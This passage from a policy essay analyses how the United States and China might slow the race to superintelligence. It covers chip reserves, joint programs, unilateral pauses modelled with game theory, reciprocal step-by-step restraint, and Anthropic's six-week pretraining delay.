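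Whether a reserve is worth this drawback depends on how dangerous a race would be without it. Forethought, the research group that published the critique, argues that someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in extinction loses little by making it faster, but someone who puts the danger at 10%, because they expect a shortage of chips to keep progress gradual, could lose a great deal.

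Suppose a reserve cuts a hidden program's chance of success from 20% to 15%, and the ban has a 50% chance of breaking down. The reserve is then worth having only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the danger of the race that follows. On the pessimistic view, it can't add more than one point. But if it raised the danger from 10% to 40%, it would add 15 points to the overall risk and remove only 5.

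These figures support keeping only a small reserve, since a complying state needs just enough chips to respond to a hidden program that has very few. One Plan A author suggests that the reserve include chips that permanently contain a relatively safe model and can't run anything else. These chips could help a country defend its networks without letting it train a new system, so they resemble Jervis's fortifications more than ordinary chips do. But enough copies of a capable model could still help design a more dangerous one.

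### A joint program

Two governments that can't trust each other's separate programs might agree to share one. *Introducing Plan A* proposes a more limited arrangement, with joint control of new chips and data centers that both sides can audit. A full joint program would put American and Chinese researchers in the same laboratories, so neither government would need to guess what the other was learning there.

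Finke sees an advantage in a single project, which could slow down without losing to anyone. Competing developers may want to spend more time on safety but fear that others will overtake them. However, the project would still build superintelligence, so the parties would have to amend a strict ban, and the system could still escape control.

It would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and Finke warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member. Governments rarely choose to create such an institution. The United States might be especially reluctant to join because its models are, by Finke's estimate, about seven months ahead of China's. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the ban could be lifted, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing.

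A joint program would not rule out a hidden one. Researchers could take what they learned back to a secret laboratory at home, so both governments would still need spies and inspections outside the shared site.

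## Restraint by one state without a guarantee

A joint program requires an agreement, but a state can hold back without one. Its rival may have promised nothing, or may have signed a ban that the state suspects the rival of breaking.

### Gains and losses

A state that builds no superintelligence can't lose control of one, and this is the only certain gain from restraint. The other gains depend on the rival. The rival will have less new work to copy or steal, although a follower seven months behind can spend about seven months repeating the leader's existing work before this slows it down. The rival may also hurry less once nobody is pulling ahead, and may take the pause as evidence of good faith.

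Each month that a state holds back alone, its lead and its bargaining power shrink. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. A leading state that has already stopped has less to threaten with and less to offer. The state loses most if its rival goes on to build superintelligence, because it then has nothing to match it.

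Suppose a rival that has promised nothing has a 60% chance of getting superintelligence first if a state holds back, and a 30% chance if the state races. If the state's own program would carry a 10% risk of disaster, racing brings a 37% total risk of one or the other. Holding back is safer only if it reassures the rival enough to cut its chance from 60% to below 37%, which is a large drop to expect from goodwill.

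A pause does more to convince a rival that a leader is sincere when insincere leaders are unlikely to pause. Suppose the rival sees a 20% chance that the leader sincerely wants both sides to stop, and that half of sincere leaders would pause first. If only 10% of insincere leaders would also pause first, a pause raises the rival's estimate to 56%. If 40% of them would, because pausing has little downside or suits them for other reasons, the estimate rises to only 24%.

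China's reaction to recent American talk of slowing down looks more like the second case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each AI company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that the American camps for and against a slowdown both want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). That reading is convenient for Beijing, but it has some basis. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has also argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A pause accompanied by tighter chip controls would give China little evidence of American good faith.

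### How the size of the lead matters

In the case that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. The table applies their formulas to leads of different sizes. It assumes that the leader considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and that it expects the winner to take everything. If both states race, the risk of catastrophe is always 15%.

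| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both race | Leader's chance if it pauses alone | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses alone | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 12.3% | Race |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 9.3% | Race |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 5.7% | Pause |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | 2.7% | Pause |
| 0.5 | 99% | 97% | 0.4% | Pause |

If a state is level with its rival, pausing alone mainly lets a less careful rival win the race, so the state gives up a great deal and barely reduces the danger. A state far ahead will probably win even at a careful pace, so it can slow down without any confidence in its rival's restraint.

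With these preferences, a modest lead of between about 0.03 and 0.17 is too large for the laggard to accept a mutual pause and too small for the leader to pause alone, so the only stable outcome is that both race. Two evenly matched states with the same preferences could settle on a mutual pause if they trusted each other enough.

The leader can change the laggard's choice by making defeat less frightening. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard races when the leader pauses unless it thinks catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the laggard expected to keep 30% of the benefits after losing, that threshold would fall to about 2.2.

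The table makes restraint look better than it is because a state that pauses can still win in this model. If the leader stopped permanently and the laggard was certain to finish, the risk of catastrophe would be 15% whether or not the leader had stopped, and the leader would have given up its chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a permanent halt by one state alone is therefore never the better choice. It would have value only if it slowed the rival or persuaded it to stop.

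A temporary pause does better in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The model is of two AI companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China. Danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate. When the danger is high enough, the leader pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower keeps racing, and its work adds no danger as long as it is behind.

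Suppose the leader's best system is six months of progress beyond what safety research can handle, and safety research advances half as fast as an AI company working at full speed. If the leader pauses, closing the gap takes a year. A leader with a 12-month lead can wait that long and still be level with its rival. If its lead is only seven months, the rival catches up after seven months, with two and a half months of progress still to close.

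The American lead is probably a matter of months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The difference in resources is much larger. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $53 billion Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the $650 billion four American companies plan to spend in one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, and estimates that the safety rules people are actually asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. So the United States could easily take precautions without losing its lead, and could pause for some months, but not for many years.

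### What each side knows about the other

The safety of a lone pause also depends on what each side knows about the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by being less careful, and finds that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

The reason is clearest with two teams and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If both know the size of the lead, the leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking pointless for the follower. If a lead of 1 is as much as a team could gain by abandoning all caution, the risk of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2, 20% with a lead of 0.8, and zero with a lead of 1 or more. When possible capabilities cover a range of 1, the risk with full knowledge averages 67% over all possible leads. If neither team knows even its own capability, each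 accepts a 50% risk. Knowledge therefore raises the risk on average, but lowers it when the lead is large.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) studies how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Roussel and colleagues cite this paper and another for the claim that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are neck and neck. If so, a leader that pauses until its rival is almost level may make the rival more reckless. But in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led to unsafe development, which suggests that a pause could make the rival less reckless by leaving it less far behind. An idealized experiment is weak evidence about how governments behave, but it is a reason not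 to assume that a narrower gap is always more dangerous.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that can each stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, then beyond a certain level of danger one company can stop and count on the other to follow. If the news arrives too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. If it arrives fairly quickly, they do stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

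The results on trust are less reassuring. If each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. Better monitoring can at first make this worse, because a company that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops has more reason to wait for that to happen. An early stop becomes stable again only when monitoring is even faster.

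A state that pauses alone should therefore make the pause easy to see while revealing little about how close it was to superintelligence. For example, it could let foreign inspectors check that its chips are idle but keep its test results private. An alarming explanation for the pause might lead the rival to think a breakthrough is near. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is named for this risk. But if the state said nothing about the dangers of superintelligence, the rival would lose one of its best reasons to stop.

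### The case against stopping alone

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) was writing about a unilateral moratorium when it warned of handing China an enormous advantage. Another article on its site argues that even a temporary limit could erode democracies' current advantages, and that good actors need advanced AI to block bad ones. AEI cites the Soviet Union's breach of the treaty against biological weapons. The United States lost little by renouncing those weapons, but a state that halted AI development could lose much more, so the comparison understates AEI's case.

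ITIF adds that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place. This objection is harder to answer because a state can accept a smaller lead in return for safety, but pausing alone may not make it much safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state level with its rival reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12% by doing so.

Many people who want to slow AI agree that one country shouldn't do it alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an October explainer for readers who favor slowing AI for everyday reasons such as lost jobs, uses game theory to argue that a unilateral slowdown fails, then covers methods of verification. ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees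 of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the American government to help develop ways to slow AI internationally because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself.

A state always does worse by stopping in a prisoner's dilemma, while in an assurance game stopping is better only if its rival is likely enough to stop too. A rival that has promised nothing gives it little reason to expect that. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws the usual conclusion that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that something constrains the other.

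The critics' argument is too strong as a general rule, because a leader with a long lead can do better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. The argument does hold for a halt with no end date and no conditions on the rival, and for most slowdowns when states are evenly matched. But it doesn't show that a state should never move first, since a short pause may set the state back little and let it learn a lot about its rival.

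### Small steps that a rival can match

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a middle course during the Cold War, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite its rival to respond, while keeping enough strength to survive if the rival took advantage. If the rival matched the concession, the next could be larger. Osgood wanted the state to keep making small concessions for a while even if the rival didn't respond, but a government that fears a hidden program will probably want its rival to match each concession before it makes another.

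In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. An earlier informal moratorium had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In both cases, each side could easily tell whether the other was testing, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide.

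In a similar sequence for AI, state A might lead state B by seven months, with B advancing at A's usual pace whenever B doesn't pause. A would take each further step only if B had matched the last one.

| Step | What A does and asks B to match | A's lead if B refuses to match this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens one large data center to the other's inspectors | 7 months |
| 2 | Stops frontier development for one month | 6 months |
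| 3 | Stops for two months | 5 months |
| 4 | Stops for three months | 4 months |

When B matches a step, A keeps its lead because both sides stand still. If B refuses at step 2, A has lost one month and can resume, whereas an unconditional six-month pause would have left it only one month ahead. Suppose that B accepts the inspections, then has a 60% chance of matching each later step. On average, A would lose about 1.3 months of its lead and get about 2 months of joint pause. The 60% is a guess, but even if B refuses at once, A loses only a month and learns something about B.

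The sequence protects A much better against an open refusal than against deceit. If B pretended to match every step while continuing at full speed, A's lead would shrink to one month by the end. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery, A would have only a 16% chance of noticing within those six months. But B would have to hide work on the scale of a leading laboratory, which satellite images and the inspections in step 1 should make difficult. A small hidden program would gain far less than six months. The early steps should therefore cover work that is hard to hide, such as the largest training runs, and leave small-scale research for later.

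The AI Futures Project prefers a larger first step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so pausing alone is useful mainly for getting a deal. The plan depends on the United States noticing quickly if talks fail and being willing to restart.

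### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company has tried a small version of restraint without a guarantee. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the statement. Anthropic delayed mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

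In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland, who reports the result, considers it a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one large training run, while the company's other research continues.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Because the wait applies to every new model, it would do more if the company kept it up, even though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a 37-day delay to superintelligence. A government planning a pause should therefore consider which work stops as well as for how long.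 A leader gives up little by stopping only the largest training runs, and a rival that understands this will not be much reassured.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other company will follow. Even if several do, that will be weak evidence about whether China would match an American pause. Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies under the same laws, and it risks losing customers to them, whereas a state could lose its independence to a rival. A reputation for caution can also attract employees and buyers to Anthropic, a benefit a state would not get.

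The delay wasn't a test of reciprocity either, because Anthropic announced it after it had begun and did not make its length depend on what competitors did. A government could offer much more than Anthropic, because it can stop every company on its territory. It would also risk much more if its rival kept going.
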